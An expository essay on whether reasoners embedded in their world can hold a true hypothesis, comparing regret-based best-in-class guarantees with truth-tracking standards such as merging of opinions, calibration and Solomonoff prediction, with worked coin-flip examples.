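# Best-in-Class Guarantees and Truth-Tracking as Standards for Embedded Reasoners

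## Why a reasoner inside the world may lack a true hypothesis

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, and is therefore smaller than that world. People, robots and running computer programs are embedded agents. The standard mathematics of learning instead describes a reasoner that looks at its world from outside and considers a set of possibilities that includes a complete and correct description of whatever produces its observations. Many of the best-known guarantees about learning depend on the set including that description.

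If a reasoner lacks a true hypothesis, it can still have a weaker guarantee that it will do about as well as the best hypothesis it has. Researchers in learning theory and in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) disagree about whether this guarantee is enough for rational belief and safe action, or whether a reasoner smaller than its world needs some other standard. How much the disagreement matters depends on whether the true hypothesis really is missing, which is less obvious than it looks.

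### Learning as weights on hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a hypothesis class, the set of models or predictors to which it can give weight, and with a prior, the starting weight of each. Every hypothesis assigns probabilities to possible observations. When evidence $e$ arrives, Bayes' rule sets the new weight of each hypothesis $h$:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

A learner might have two hypotheses about a coin, one that it is fair and one that it lands heads three times in four, and give each a weight of 1/2. After one head, the weights become 2/5 and 3/5 respectively. The learner makes its own forecast by averaging the hypotheses' forecasts by weight.

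Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. The assumption holds if the coin lands heads three times in four, but fails if it lands heads 60% of the time. Game theorists use the term "grain of truth" for positive prior probability on the true environment, especially when that environment contains other learning agents. A poker player has a grain of truth if she gives some weight, however small, to her opponent's actual way of playing.

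What does the two-hypothesis learner do with the 60% coin? It ends up almost certain that the coin is fair. To see why takes a way of keeping score. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened: with logarithms to base 2, a forecaster who gave rain a chance of 1/4 pays 2 bits when it rains. Regret is how much worse a learner did in total than a stated comparator, so a learner that paid 40 bits over a month in which its best hypothesis paid 33 has a regret of 7. KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution, $Q$, when another, $P$, generates the data:

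$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Encoding flips of the 60% coin takes about 0.03 more bits per flip on average under the fair-coin hypothesis than under the true probability, and about 0.08 more under the three-in-four hypothesis. The weight therefore shifts toward the fair-coin hypothesis, even though both hypotheses are false.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days for which it forecast a 30% chance of rain. A relative guarantee, such as a cap on regret, limits how poorly a reasoner can perform compared with a class of hypotheses, but does not guarantee correctness.

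The Solomonoff prior comes up constantly in this literature because it covers all computable predictors. It gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The prior weights a sequence by how likely a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, is to output it when given random coin flips as its program. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives this weight, up to a constant factor, as the sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over the programs $p$ whose output begins with the sequence, where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. A 20-bit program that prints alternating heads and tails therefore starts with a weight of about one in a million, and a 40-bit program with about one in a trillion. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent used as a benchmark for ideal intelligence, chooses the actions with the highest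 expected reward under a prior of this kind.

### The argument from size

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of embedded agents, compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. Emmy lives in the environment she is trying to change. An exact model of that environment would have to include an exact model of Emmy, which would be as big as Emmy, and she would still have to fit in the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant summarize the problem as "an agent can't fit inside its own head." A Bayesian Emmy would need more than one such model, because she has to represent the true world and every rival hypothesis, then use evidence to judge among them.

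In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) have since formalised the size claim. They treat the world as an unbounded computation that can run any algorithm, and the agent as an automaton that occupies a finite patch of it. They prove that the size of such an agent's internal state space constrains it, however large the agent is. Their example world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

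Life also shows a weakness in the argument, because a description of a world can be far smaller than the world. The rule takes only a few lines to write down, so an agent living in the grid could easily store it, along with the starting pattern if that pattern is regular. Together, the rule and the starting pattern determine every later state of the grid, including the agent. An agent with $n$ bits of memory can distinguish at most $2^n$ worlds, so if there are many more possible worlds than that, most of them have no description that fits in its memory. But the agent only has to describe the world it is in, and that world may be orderly enough to have a short description.

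The description can also include the agent itself without starting an infinite regress. Quines, for example, are programs that print their own complete source text. A quine holds a coded copy of its working part. It prints that copy decoded to reproduce the working part, and prints it unchanged to reproduce the copy. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, applies the general theorem behind quines, Kleene's second recursion theorem, to whole universes. If a Turing machine can compute a universe's dynamics, and that universe can run any Turing machine, then the universe can simulate itself, including the computer running the simulation.

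This is a counterexample to the slogan about heads, but it helps Emmy less than it seems to. In Wolpert's set-up, the computer's memory can grow as far as it needs to while the rest of the universe stays finite, so the computer is hardly a reasoner smaller than its world. His definition of simulation also sets no deadline, so the computer may not output the universe's state at noon until long after noon. Wolpert's earlier paper, *Physical limits of inference* (2007), proves limits on what any device can predict about a universe that contains it. These limits hold whatever the physical laws and however powerful the device. The exact description may well fit inside the world, therefore, even though no one inside can foresee everything it implies.

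Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge, as an objection to their own position, that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. That agent has the true hypothesis in the ordinary sense, but the hypothesis is of little use for Bayesian learning, because Bayes' rule needs $P(e \mid h)$, the probability of what just happened given the hypothesis. If Emmy has the exact laws of physics as her hypothesis but cannot calculate whether they made rain likely this morning, she cannot tell whether to raise or lower her confidence in them when it rains. Uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs is called logical uncertainty, and handling it requires something other than Bayes' rule. One attempt is logical induction, which scores beliefs by whether bounded traders could exploit them.

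### The argument from computation

The argument is therefore probably better made about computation than about storage. In an interview with Filan (2021), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that a learner has to run its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the learner does, and the learner itself takes too much to be one of them. Suppose a program has one second to make each forecast and runs a thousand hypotheses one after another. Each gets about a millisecond. Barring some shortcut, none of them can predict a process that takes a full second of such computing to predict, and the program's own next forecast is one such process. Kosoy adds that an agent that hears a prediction of its behaviour may do the opposite, a paradox that faster computing would not remove.

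Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls this limit irreflexivity and extends it to the world around the learner. A world that contains the learner is at least as hard to compute as the learner, so the true world is outside the learner's hypothesis class. The same is true of worlds that contain other sufficiently capable agents. If Omega, a powerful predictor, has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself.

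Even a reasoner with unlimited computing power may lack a true hypothesis. AIXI has unlimited computing power, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that its actions come from a process at a harder level of uncomputability than any environment among its hypotheses. A history that includes those actions therefore has a source outside the class. Some idealised agents avoid this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) constructs agents that give positive probability to the universes containing them. It relies on reflective oracles, mathematical devices that answer questions about machines which consult the same oracle. These oracles randomise where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. The construction shows that a hypothesis class can coherently include the reasoner itself, but it does not provide such a class for a reasoner with a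 finite computing budget.

A commenter on Gelb's post disputed the inference that a learner cannot learn a hypothesis it cannot run. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every graph (a set of points with lines between some of them). The learner has two hypotheses. The number is the size of either the largest clique, a group of points all joined to one another, or the largest independent set, a group of points with no joins between them. No efficient learner can hope to compute either quantity for large graphs. But if the learner may pick its own test case, it can tell which hypothesis is true with one query. It draws $n$ points, joins every pair, and asks for the number, which will be $n$ if the function measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets.

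The example shows that a learner can identify a truth it could never simulate, but not that it can then use that truth to forecast, because it still can't compute the number for the next large graph. Kosoy granted the point in her reply but called it mostly immaterial, because learnable classes rarely contain hypotheses that nobody can evaluate, outside contrived cases. She finds it extremely implausible that any class can be specified in practice, can feasibly be learned, and also includes an exact description of the real universe. People build learners because they don't already know what the world is like, so the class they specify has to be broad and mostly uninformative.

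Kosoy presents this as plausible, not proven. Nobody has proved that a machine's hypothesis class could not contain the true laws along with an efficient way to derive their consequences. But a designer who assumed that it did would be relying on luck, and any guarantees based on that assumption would hold only if it were true.

### Two coins that are not coins

How much a missing truth costs depends on how the truth differs from the hypotheses at hand. Gelb brings this out with a learner that watches coin flips and assumes that they are independent, that the coin has some fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely beforehand. Its forecasts then follow Laplace's rule of succession. After $h$ heads in $N$ flips,

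$$P(\text{next flip is heads}) = \frac{h+1}{N+2}$$

If the flips strictly alternate, with heads on odd rounds and tails on even ones, the truth is outside the class, because no biased coin does that. The forecast still settles at 1/2, which is the best that any coin in the class can offer. This forecast is calibrated, since it matches how often heads come up, but the learner misses the alternating pattern and loses about one bit per flip as a result.

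Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. After the first three runs, the learner has seen 5 heads in 7 flips, so the rule gives heads a probability of 6/9 just before 8 tails in a row. That probability takes three tails to fall to 1/2 and is still 6/16 before the last one. The learner has then seen 10 tails in 15 flips and gives tails a probability of 11/17, just before 16 heads in a row. The number of flips for which the forecast favors the wrong outcome grows with the runs, from 3 in the run of 8 to 5 in the run of 16 and 11 in the run of 32. More data does not help, because the share of heads keeps swinging between roughly one third and two thirds.

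The learner does well by the standard of regret, however. Its log loss over the first 15 flips is about 15.6 bits. The best single coin in hindsight, one that lands heads a third of the time, would have had a loss of 13.8 bits, so the learner's regret is less than 2 bits. But no coin in its class predicts the flips well, and a hypothesis that encoded the doubling would have had no loss.

A wider class would fix this particular failure. A short program prints the doubling runs, so a learner with the Solomonoff prior would learn to predict them. But an embedded agent would still have trouble with patterns that take more computation than it can perform. Demski and Garrabrant list what can then go wrong: the weights may oscillate forever, as they do here; probabilities may be poorly calibrated; and estimates of averages, hidden quantities or causal structure may be badly off.

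How to interpret this depends partly on what the weights mean. Kosoy treats them as beliefs. Every hypothesis a Bayesian agent has is easy to compute, so the agent believes with probability one that the world is easy to compute. This "dogmatic belief" is false, so she isn't surprised that it causes trouble. She proposes replacing single distributions with credal sets, which are closed convex sets of distributions, when nothing justifies picking one distribution. Demski and Garrabrant offer another reading, in which the weights measure trust in experts. A learner with the Solomonoff prior then commits only to losing little compared with any computable predictor, not to the world being computable. Bayes' rule guarantees this whatever the world is like. That is a substantial guarantee to have without assumptions about the world, but they want a theory of embedded agents to offer more than matching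 the best available hypothesis.

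## The case for doing as well as the best available hypothesis

The usual defence of a relative guarantee is that nobody can honestly promise more. A learner can be guaranteed never to do much worse than any rival it considered, whatever the sequence of observations, even if an adversary chooses the sequence to make it predict badly. It can't be guaranteed to find the truth, because the world may be one it never considered, or one so chaotic that no forecasting method works.

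Much of the theory comes from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice, in which an expert is anything that issues forecasts, such as a line of code or a weather bureau. *How to Use Expert Advice*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, makes no assumptions about where the sequence being predicted comes from, and scores an algorithm by how many more mistakes it is expected to make than the best expert. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* that the usual notion of risk is undefined without a probabilistic model. A forecaster who doesn't assume a model therefore needs another standard, and some comparison of this kind is hard to avoid.

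### What a low prior costs

For a Bayesian learner the guarantee is easy to prove. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that hypothesis $h$ gives to a whole sequence of observations $x$, and let $\pi(h)$ be its prior weight. The learner's own probability for the sequence, $M(x)$, is the weighted average over all its hypotheses. Dropping every term but one can only make the sum smaller:

$$M(x) = \sum_g \pi(g)\,g(x) \;\geq\; \pi(h)\,h(x)$$

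The probabilities of successive observations multiply, so their logarithms add, and a forecaster's total log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives

$$\underbrace{-\log_2 M(x)}_{\text{learner's loss}} \;\leq\; \underbrace{-\log_2 h(x)}_{h\text{'s loss}} + \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves the bound in essentially this way, without assuming anything about $x$. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1024, the learner can lose at most 10 bits more than that hypothesis, however long the sequence is.

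The limit exists because the learner shifts weight toward hypotheses that predict better than it does. Once the hypothesis that started at 1/1024 is 9 bits ahead of the learner, it holds half the weight. At 10 bits it would hold all the weight, and the learner would copy its forecasts from then on.

Log loss makes learning unusually easy. Suppose instead that the loss in each round is between 0 and 1, for example the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Copying whichever expert has the best record so far can then fail badly. Take two experts, one who always says 1 and one who always says 0, and a forecaster who must copy one of them in each round. An adversary can make the forecaster wrong every time, even though one of the two experts must be right in at least half the rounds.

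Averaging the experts avoids this. The standard method multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \cdot \text{loss}}$ after every round, where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets how sharply the weights respond to a bad forecast. Bayes' rule is the special case with log loss, in natural logarithms, and $\eta = 1$. A paper on bidding in auctions, *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025), restates Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's theorem about the method. With $N$ experts, $T$ rounds and losses between 0 and 1,

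$$\text{regret} \;\leq\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta\,T}{8}$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to abandon bad experts, and a large $\eta$ makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts. The bound is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the total regret is at most about 186, or 0.019 a round. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves a bound for learners that don't know the number of rounds in advance, which is about 263 in this example. The bound is also about 263 if the number of rounds is known but there are a million experts instead of a thousand. Total regret keeps growing with $T$, but regret per round shrinks toward zero, and for losses of this general kind no method can improve on the square-root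 rate.

### Competing with every program

The bound for Bayesian learners also covers infinitely many hypotheses, so it applies to the Solomonoff prior. Sterkenburg separates two ways of defending that prior. One is reliability, meaning that the learner's forecasts converge to the right probabilities if a computable process generates the data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) appeals to reliability when it treats all computable environments as experts and concludes that some expert will do well in any given environment. This follows only if the environment is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish once remarked that nature, as far as he knew, was not restricted to what is computable, though statisticians were.

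The other defence, optimality, starts from the second half of that remark. Whatever the world is like, the forecasting methods that people can build are programs, so a learner that does almost as well as every program does almost as well as anything anyone could have built. The Solomonoff learner falls behind a 20-bit program by at most 20 bits plus a constant, even on a sequence that no program could produce. If every program does badly on the sequence, the learner will too, but nobody could have built anything much better.

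Unfortunately, the learner is not itself a program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the underlying argument in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. Suppose some program could compete with all programs. We could run it and, at each step, set the next bit to whichever value it considered no more likely than the other. This procedure is itself a program, so the resulting sequence is computable and some other program predicts it perfectly. The original program loses at least one bit in every round, so its regret grows without limit.

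Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin partly avoided this by weakening what counts as computable. In their version, a program can approach the learner's probability for a whole sequence from below. But the forecast for the next bit is a ratio of two such probabilities, and an approximation to it may get worse before it gets better, with no way to tell when it is close. Stopping the calculation after a fixed time gives an ordinary program, so Putnam's argument applies again. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

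Doing as well as the best available hypothesis seems like the right standard for an embedded agent. The agent can run a finite list of predictors and get the full guarantee relative to them, though it can't compete with every program.

### A reply to Hume

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses these bounds to answer David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that nothing justifies projecting past patterns into the future, because the obvious justification, that doing so has worked until now, is itself such a projection. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach tried to prove only that induction succeeds if any method does. His rule was to estimate an event's long-run frequency by its frequency so far. If a long-run frequency exists, the rule's estimates will converge to it. Reichenbach was wrong to think that no method could succeed if none exists. The coin whose runs of heads and tails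 keep doubling in length has no long-run frequency of heads, but a short program or a clairvoyant could predict it without error.

Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, applies the argument to methods rather than events. His forecaster records how well every accessible method has done and averages their predictions using exponential weights. If a clairvoyant really did keep beating the scientists, the forecaster would come to follow the clairvoyant. After $n$ rounds with $m$ methods, its average shortfall against the best of them is at most $1.77\sqrt{\ln m / n}$. This guarantee assumes nothing about the future. Schurz then adds the empirical premise that methods that project observed patterns have so far had a much better record than guesswork or purported clairvoyance, so a forecaster of this kind is now justified in favoring them.

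Schurz calls a method accessible if the forecaster can see its predictions, even if the forecaster can't understand the method or run it. A small embedded agent can therefore have a guarantee relative to forecasters far larger than itself, provided that they publish their forecasts in time.

Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, judged that the argument "comes remarkably close to its grand aim" of justifying induction. However, he thinks the empirical step must show that science has outdone its competitors by a wide margin. Suppose science holds 20% of the weight and a thousand rival methods hold 0.08% each. Science has by far the largest single weight, but if the rivals agree with one another, their combined 80% determines the forecast. Even if science has the required margin, Sterkenburg argues, the argument only justifies following it for now, since a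 rival could start to do better later.

Schurz accepts that the justification depends on the evidence to date, but replies that the same is true of every scientific theory. He also argues that today's evidence can support a method's forecasts for the distant future, not only the next round, although he concedes that laws claimed to hold forever need some further principle. Other critics question the second step. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, questions whether a justification for weighing methods by their records carries over to ordinary induction at all.

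For a reasoner inside the world, "for now" is a mild restriction, because the reasoner has to make a forecast now and can reweigh its methods later. The choice of methods is more worrying. In a companion paper, Sterkenburg argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that still holds as the pool of methods expands. Schurz has results for growing pools, but no such result guarantees that a forecaster will do as well as a method nobody has thought of yet.

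### Convergence and calibration without the truth

Regret bounds limit a learner's score but don't determine what it will believe. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false will eventually concentrate its posterior weight on a particular set of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) proved a modern version in which the weight gathers near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

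The earlier example of the coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows why. On average, the hypothesis with the smaller KL divergence gains on its rival with every flip. The fair-coin hypothesis gains about 0.05 bits per flip, so after 10,000 flips it is typically about 490 bits ahead, or odds of $2^{490}$ to 1.

Unlike the regret bounds, this result rests on assumptions about the world. Kleijn and van der Vaart assume the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Hypotheses may also tie for closest to that distribution, and Berk gave an example in which the weight never settles.

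In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can guarantee calibration on any sequence of outcomes. They describe a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can win by sending snow on exactly those days when the forecast chance of snow is below 50%. But if the forecaster picks its forecasts partly at random, and Nature must choose the day's weather without seeing the result of the draw, the forecaster can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies. Very little randomness is needed. A forecaster wavering between 49% and 51% can toss a coin, and Nature then can't tell whether the forecast will be above or below 50%.

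This achievement shows that calibration alone proves little. The learner that settled on 50% for strictly alternating flips was, in the long run, as well calibrated as someone who called every flip correctly. Foster and Hart (2023) showed how to add calibration to existing expertise. In their simplest procedure, the forecaster replaces each probability of rain an expert states with the frequency of rain so far on days when the expert stated it. If it has rained on 70% of the days for which the expert said 30%, the forecaster says 70%. This corrects the numbers while keeping the expert's ability to tell one kind of day from another. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) extends the procedure to many other ways of scoring forecasts.

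Belot proved in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that every forecasting system fails even a weak test of calibration on typical sequences, which seems to contradict Foster and Vohra's theorem. To pass the test, a system's average error must approach zero separately on the days when it forecasts at least 50% and on the days when it forecasts less.

Belot's proof also uses a game. Two players take turns adding days to the weather record, as many as they like each time. The second player adds a day with snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and a day without snow otherwise, until the average error in one of the groups reaches 25 percentage points. Whatever the first player does, the second can restore an error of that size on every later turn, so the errors never shrink to zero for good. Topologists call a set of sequences negligible when the second player can always keep the record out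 of it. The set of sequences on which a given system is calibrated is therefore negligible.

Both theorems can hold because they order the choices differently. Belot starts from a forecasting rule and finds the sequences that defeat it. Foster and Vohra let the forecaster toss its coins after Nature's choice is fixed. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the opponent in this setting as one who sees everything the forecaster does except its randomization. Once all the coin tosses are specified, the forecaster is following a fixed rule, and typical sequences defeat that rule as they do any other. But for any one sequence, the forecaster has almost no chance of getting coin tosses that would make it fail.

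"Typical" doesn't mean probable, either. A forecaster who says 50% every day fails Belot's test on typical sequences, but passes with probability one if a fair coin decides the weather. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how often real forecasters will go wrong. It is more of a problem for the idea that Bayesian beliefs are the rational ones. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in the 1980s that every Bayesian forecaster is certain of its own calibration. Belot asks how it can be rational to be certain of success when success is rare among the sequences one might see.

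### A fair coin with the fair hypothesis left out

A small example shows how a learner can meet the relative standard and still have bad beliefs. The coin is fair. The learner has two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.6 and that it is 0.4, and gives each a weight of 1/2. Every head multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. After $H$ heads and $T$ tails, the odds are

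$$1.5^{\,H-T}$$

When heads are 10 ahead, the odds are about 58 to 1 and the learner forecasts heads with a probability just under 0.6. But with a fair coin, the lead keeps returning to zero and eventually exceeds any given size in both directions, with probability one. The learner therefore alternates forever between being almost certain of one hypothesis and almost certain of the other. After 10,000 flips the lead is typically around 80 one way or the other, and a lead of 80 puts the odds above 100 trillion to 1 in favor of one hypothesis, even though both are equally wrong.

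Measured by regret, the learner has done very well. Each hypothesis began with a weight of 1/2, so the learner's total loss is always at most one bit more than that of the better hypothesis. But the better hypothesis is a poor forecaster, and over 10,000 flips it typically loses about 270 bits more than someone who says 50% every time. The learner itself said 50% before the first flip, which was correct, because its equal weights averaged 0.6 and 0.4. Updating by Bayes' rule then moved its forecasts away from the truth, and a learner that shifted its weights more slowly would have stayed close for longer.

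The example also shows the faults that Demski and Garrabrant say a bounded loss can leave in place. The learner's forecasts oscillate, and they are also badly calibrated. The coin has no memory, so heads come up half the time even on flips where the forecast is near 0.6. Randomized forecasts in the style of Foster and Vohra would fix the calibration without any knowledge of the coin, so the miscalibration comes from the Bayesian mixture and not from the learner's ignorance.

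Estimates of averages go wrong as well. The learner will usually expect either nearly 600 or just over 400 heads in the next 1,000 flips. The error can be much larger for quantities that depend on rare events. If an insurer assigns an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 to a billion-dollar claim that can't happen, its log loss increases by about 0.00014 bits a year, but it overestimates its average annual costs by $100,000. A bigger claim with the same probability would increase the overestimate but not the log loss.

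The learner can also be wrong about hidden variables and causes. Suppose the first hypothesis attributes the extra heads to a magnet under the table, and the second attributes the extra tails to a lump of lead in the coin. When heads is 10 ahead, the learner is 98% sure there is a magnet, and would expect fewer heads if someone moved the coin to another table. There is no magnet, and moving the coin would change nothing, but the learner's score on the flips depends only on the probabilities it gave to heads and tails.

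The swings continue forever only if the coin's chance of heads is exactly midway between the hypotheses. If the chance is 51%, the 0.6 hypothesis is slightly closer to the truth, and the weight eventually settles on it. The learner then stops oscillating but keeps forecasting a 60% chance of heads, even though heads comes up 51% of the time.

A defender of the relative standard can reply that the learner should have included the fair coin. With three equally weighted hypotheses, it would never lose more than 1.6 bits to the true one, and it would soon forecast close to 50% and stay there. Doubling the number of equally weighted hypotheses adds only one bit to the bound, so there's little reason to leave out anything plausible. But it also roughly doubles the computation, because the learner has to run every hypothesis, unless some of them share work. An embedded agent would run out of computing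 time long before the extra bits became a problem, and its guarantee would cover only the hypotheses it had time to run and the outside forecasts it could obtain.

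## The case for keeping the truth among the hypotheses

The learner that kept switching between a magnet and a lump of lead as its explanation lacked the hypothesis that the coin was fair. Adding it would have improved both the learner's score and its beliefs, and the beliefs matter more to anyone who has to act.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, argues that accurate belief is the essential property for a general-purpose agent, because the agent needs to know what its actions will lead to. Suppose an event has a chance of 1/3 each day and a learner puts it at 1/4. If the learner only has to guess whether the event will happen, it always guesses no. Someone who knew the true chance would do the same, so the learner's regret, counted in wrong guesses, stays at zero. Suppose both are then offered a bet that costs $1 and pays $3.50 if the event happens. The informed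 person takes the bet because it is worth about $1.17, but the learner values it at 88 cents and refuses.

### When beliefs converge

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central theorem in 1962. Let $P$ be the distribution that generates the observations and $M$ the learner's probabilities. $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $M$ if every event with probability zero under $M$ also has probability zero under $P$. Roughly, the learner hasn't ruled out anything that might happen. If this condition holds, then with $P$-probability one,

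$$\sup_A \big|\,M(A \mid x_{1:t}) - P(A \mid x_{1:t})\,\big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The supremum runs over every event $A$, including events that no finite amount of data can settle, such as heads coming up half the time in the long run. The learner's largest error about any future event therefore shrinks to zero, which statisticians call merging. Two learners with compatible opinions also merge with each other, so Bayesians often cite the theorem to show that differences between priors don't matter much in the end.

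A grain of truth is enough for absolute continuity. If the learner gives the true hypothesis a weight $w > 0$, then $M(A) \geq w\,P(A)$ for every event, so $M(A)$ can be zero only if $P(A)$ is. But absolute continuity doesn't require a grain of truth, as one of Leike's examples shows. A coin lands heads two times in three until its first tail, and is fair from then on. The learner is certain that the coin is fair throughout, so its only hypothesis is false. The first tail takes three flips on average to arrive, and after it the learner's predictions are exactly right. They would stay wrong only if the coin landed heads forever, which has probability zero.

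One example of failure is a learner that is certain a coin has a one-third chance of heads when the chance is really two-thirds. Every finite sequence of flips is possible under either chance, so the learner will never see anything it considered impossible. But it gives probability zero to heads coming up more than half the time in the long run, which is what will happen. Because it is certain, it will keep expecting heads one time in three however many flips it sees.

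Many useful learners fall between these examples. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the learner follows Laplace's rule. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, it forecasts heads with probability 601/1002, and its forecasts will keep approaching 60%. But because it spread its belief over a continuum of biases, it gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 60%, however many flips it sees. The learner merges only weakly, which means that its probabilities converge to the true ones for any fixed number of flips ahead, but not for all future events. Leike notes that no learner can merge strongly with coins of every possible bias.

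Weak merging is enough to forecast tomorrow's weather, but a planner may need more. Leike proves that an agent whose beliefs merge strongly learns to estimate the total reward its behavior will bring, however far ahead it looks. With weak merging, the proof requires a fixed limit on how far ahead rewards matter much to the agent.

Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) prove in *Merging and Testing Opinions* that a learner that gives every finite sequence some positive probability can't merge strongly without absolute continuity. This is because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Suppose the learner gives zero probability to an event that may happen. In the worlds where it does happen, someone who knew $P$ would become more and more confident of it as the observations came in, while the learner stayed at zero, so their disagreement would grow toward the maximum.

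### What the Solomonoff prior promises

The obvious way to keep the truth among the hypotheses is to rule out as little as possible. The Solomonoff prior gives positive weight to every computable distribution, so if one of them generates the data, the learner's beliefs merge with the truth.

There is also a bound on the total error, which follows from the regret bound once the truth is among the hypotheses. The learner's expected regret against the truth is a KL divergence, and in natural logarithms the KL divergence in each round is at least as large as the squared error. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the result, a bound on the sum over all future rounds:

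$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sum_{a}\big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - P(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\leq\; K(P)\,\ln 2$$

Here $a$ ranges over the possible next observations and $K(P)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $P$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If the world is a 100-bit program that produces binary data, the total squared error is at most about 69. A forecast that is off by 10 percentage points adds 0.02 to the sum, so the learner should make errors of that size or larger in no more than about 3,470 rounds, out of infinitely many. The bound is stronger if the program is deterministic. Each time the learner's best guess is wrong, it had given the actual outcome a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence falls by at least half. That probability never falls below $2^{-100}$, so the learner can guess wrong at most 100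 times.

Solomonoff published the first bound of this kind 14 years after proposing the prior, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes that bound as the main justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

We can't tell from the bound when the errors will come. Suppose a coin always lands heads. A program that prints heads until flip one billion and then prints a tail is only slightly longer than one that prints heads forever, and the first 999,999,999 heads give no reason to prefer either. The learner's doubt therefore rises again at flip one billion, and at every other flip whose number has a short description. These flips become rare enough that the doubts have a finite sum, but Leike points out that convergence is slower than any computable rate, so nobody could write down a schedule by which the learner is sure to reach ever-higher levels of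 confidence. The bound is also only an average over histories. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that it makes future loss small after most histories, but that an unlucky learner may still make much of its error later.

On the other hand, the Solomonoff prior can predict well even when the truth is not among its hypotheses. If no program can compute a coin's bias, the prior gives the true distribution no weight and never merges strongly with it. But the prior includes coins with biases arbitrarily close to the true one, and Leike shows that its forecasts of the next flip are accurate except in a fraction of rounds that shrinks to zero.

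An agent that acts has a further problem, because its beliefs converge only along the course of action it follows. Suppose a gambler knows that one slot machine pays $1 half the time, and thinks a second pays $1 either 90% or 30% of the time. The true figure is 90%, but he gives it a weight of only 1/10. He therefore expects 36 cents per play from the second machine and 50 cents from the first, and if he cares only about the next payout, he plays the first forever. All his forecasts about his own future are accurate, but he never gets evidence about the second machine, so the true hypothesis keeps its weight of 1/10. A more patient gambler might try the second machine, though experiments carry risks.

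### What a computable learner must leave out

According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), any predictor that guarantees a finite total error in every computable world must be incomputable. Putnam's argument, which limits how well a program can compete with other programs, also shows why a program can't have all computable worlds among its hypotheses.

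Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, works out what this means for a learner's beliefs. In Putnam's sequence, which Neth calls the diagonal sequence, the next bit is never the one the learner considers more likely. The learner's probability for the sequence so far therefore at least halves with every bit after the first, and its probability for the whole infinite sequence is zero. Absolute continuity fails even though the world is a definite program.

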